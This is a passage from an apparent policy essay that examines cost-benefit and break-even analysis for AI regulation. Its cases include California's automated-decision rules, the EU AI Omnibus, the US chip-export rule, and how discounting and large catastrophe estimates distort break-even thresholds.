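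The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the cost over ten years at $4.8 billion, down from $9.7 billion. Only part of the reduction came from changing the rules. The agency also decided that every business should already be following a security framework under existing law, so it cut the estimated hours for every audit by 30%. It estimated that only a tenth of the businesses would have to comply with the automated-decision rules, citing its own "knowledge and expertise".

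Meanwhile, the estimated benefits rose from $186 billion over ten years to $282 billion, though the rules had become weaker and would take effect more slowly. The benefit in the tenth year rose by 67%, from $66.3 billion to $111 billion. The agency had shifted the ten-year period one year later, and one more year of growth at 66% would produce almost exactly this increase. The agency therefore seems to have kept the growth rate that Genest and Williams had shown to be wrong.

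The comparison with alternatives is worse. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the official form for the final rules, gives these ten-year totals:

| | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Less strict alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

By these figures, loosening the rules would make them more expensive, and tightening them would prevent less crime. The agency had probably updated the figures for its own rules but not those for the alternatives. Anyone who read the three rows together could have caught this, but the signed form still went into the official record.

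The cost estimate probably influenced the rules, since the board asked for a lower one and got it, though lobbyists and the governor were pushing the same way. The benefit estimate doesn't seem to have influenced anything. None of the estimated benefits came from the automated-decision rules, which were the part of the package about AI and cost $448 million over ten years. The agency didn't consider catastrophic risk, which is reasonable for a privacy rule.

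### Decisions without a full analysis

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen several of its digital laws, including the AI Act. The AI part, known as the AI Omnibus, delays some obligations and weakens others. It had no full impact assessment. The campaign group EDRi (2026) complains that the Commission relied heavily on "reality check" meetings with industry, and ECNL's *AI Omnibus* says those meetings mostly left out civil society. Both groups oppose the changes, but *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute, also says it was already too late to assess the AI part properly.

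The Commission presented the package as technical simplification that would save businesses billions. But delaying a safety rule also allows whatever harm the rule would have prevented in the meantime. An impact assessment would have had to at least mention that harm. Without one, it is easy to treat the harm as zero, as US officials once did with harm from carbon emissions. The Commission had also done no impact assessment for an earlier package of the same kind, on other subjects. In July 2025 the EU's Ombudsman asked why, and why the internal consultation on that package had lasted only 24 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman asks European Commission for clarification*.

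The US rule most closely connected to catastrophic AI risk was probably the January 2025 rule on chip exports. It limited the sale of advanced AI chips to most countries and controlled exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a draft for comment, so the Commerce Department issued the rule and asked for comments afterward. Nobody outside the government had the chance to find a mistake before the rule was final, as Genest and Williams did in California. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

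### Break-even analysis

Security rules were hard to assess with cost–benefit analysis long before AI, because nobody knows how often terrorists would attack without a given rule. Hahn and Tetlock mention that US rules from 2003 and 2004 with more than $3 billion in costs had no monetized benefits, and they list homeland security among the areas where benefits are hard to value.

Circular A-4 suggests break-even analysis, in which the agency calculates how likely or how large a harm must be for a measure to be worth its cost, and leaves readers to judge whether the real danger is above that level. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for measures such as airport body scanners. Critics can use the method too. In 2011 John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated that the extra $75 billion a year the United States was spending on domestic security would have to stop more than four attacks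 a day like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. Readers don't need a model of terrorism to doubt that the spending stopped that many.

For AI, suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise:

Reduction needed in the yearly probability = $1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.1 percentage points

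What that requires depends on how high the risk was to begin with:

| Yearly risk without the rule | Share of the risk that the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | All of it |
| 0.05% | The rule can't pay for itself |

Two officials who put the yearly risk at 1% and 5% can both support the rule if they think it would remove a tenth of the danger. They don't have to agree on the risk, just as the colonels could agree on RAND's ranking of bases without agreeing on the likelihood of war. An official who puts the risk at 0.05% should oppose the rule however well it works. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to basing policy on a probability that nobody can justify. The government still has to judge the probability, but only whether it is above or below a threshold.

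If the money is spent now and the danger is thirty years away, discounting raises the required reduction in yearly risk from 0.1 points to about 0.24 at 3% a year and 0.76 at 7%. Both rates are in the reinstated circular, so the choice between them could determine whether a rule passes. The cost estimate may also be too low. Genest and Williams cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise GDP by 7%, which they translate into $400 billion a year for California by 2036. A rule that cost $1 billion to comply with and also sacrificed 1% of that gain would cost $5 billion a year, and would need to lower the yearly risk by 0.5 points.

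The method is almost useless for human extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans are a loss of $3,400 trillion, so a rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of extinction by about 1 in 3.4 million. Even at Chevalier's $0.75 million per life, the required reduction is only about 1 in 255,000. Officials could claim that much for almost any rule with some connection to AI safety, and nobody could show otherwise. They would face the same problem as in Karnofsky's space charity example, where one enormous number determines the conclusion.

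An official also can't use such a low break-even point to judge whether a rule helps or hurts. If requiring companies to publish their models' weights and forbidding them to do so each cost $1 billion a year, both rules would have the same break-even point, and supporters of each could say that their rule easily meets it.
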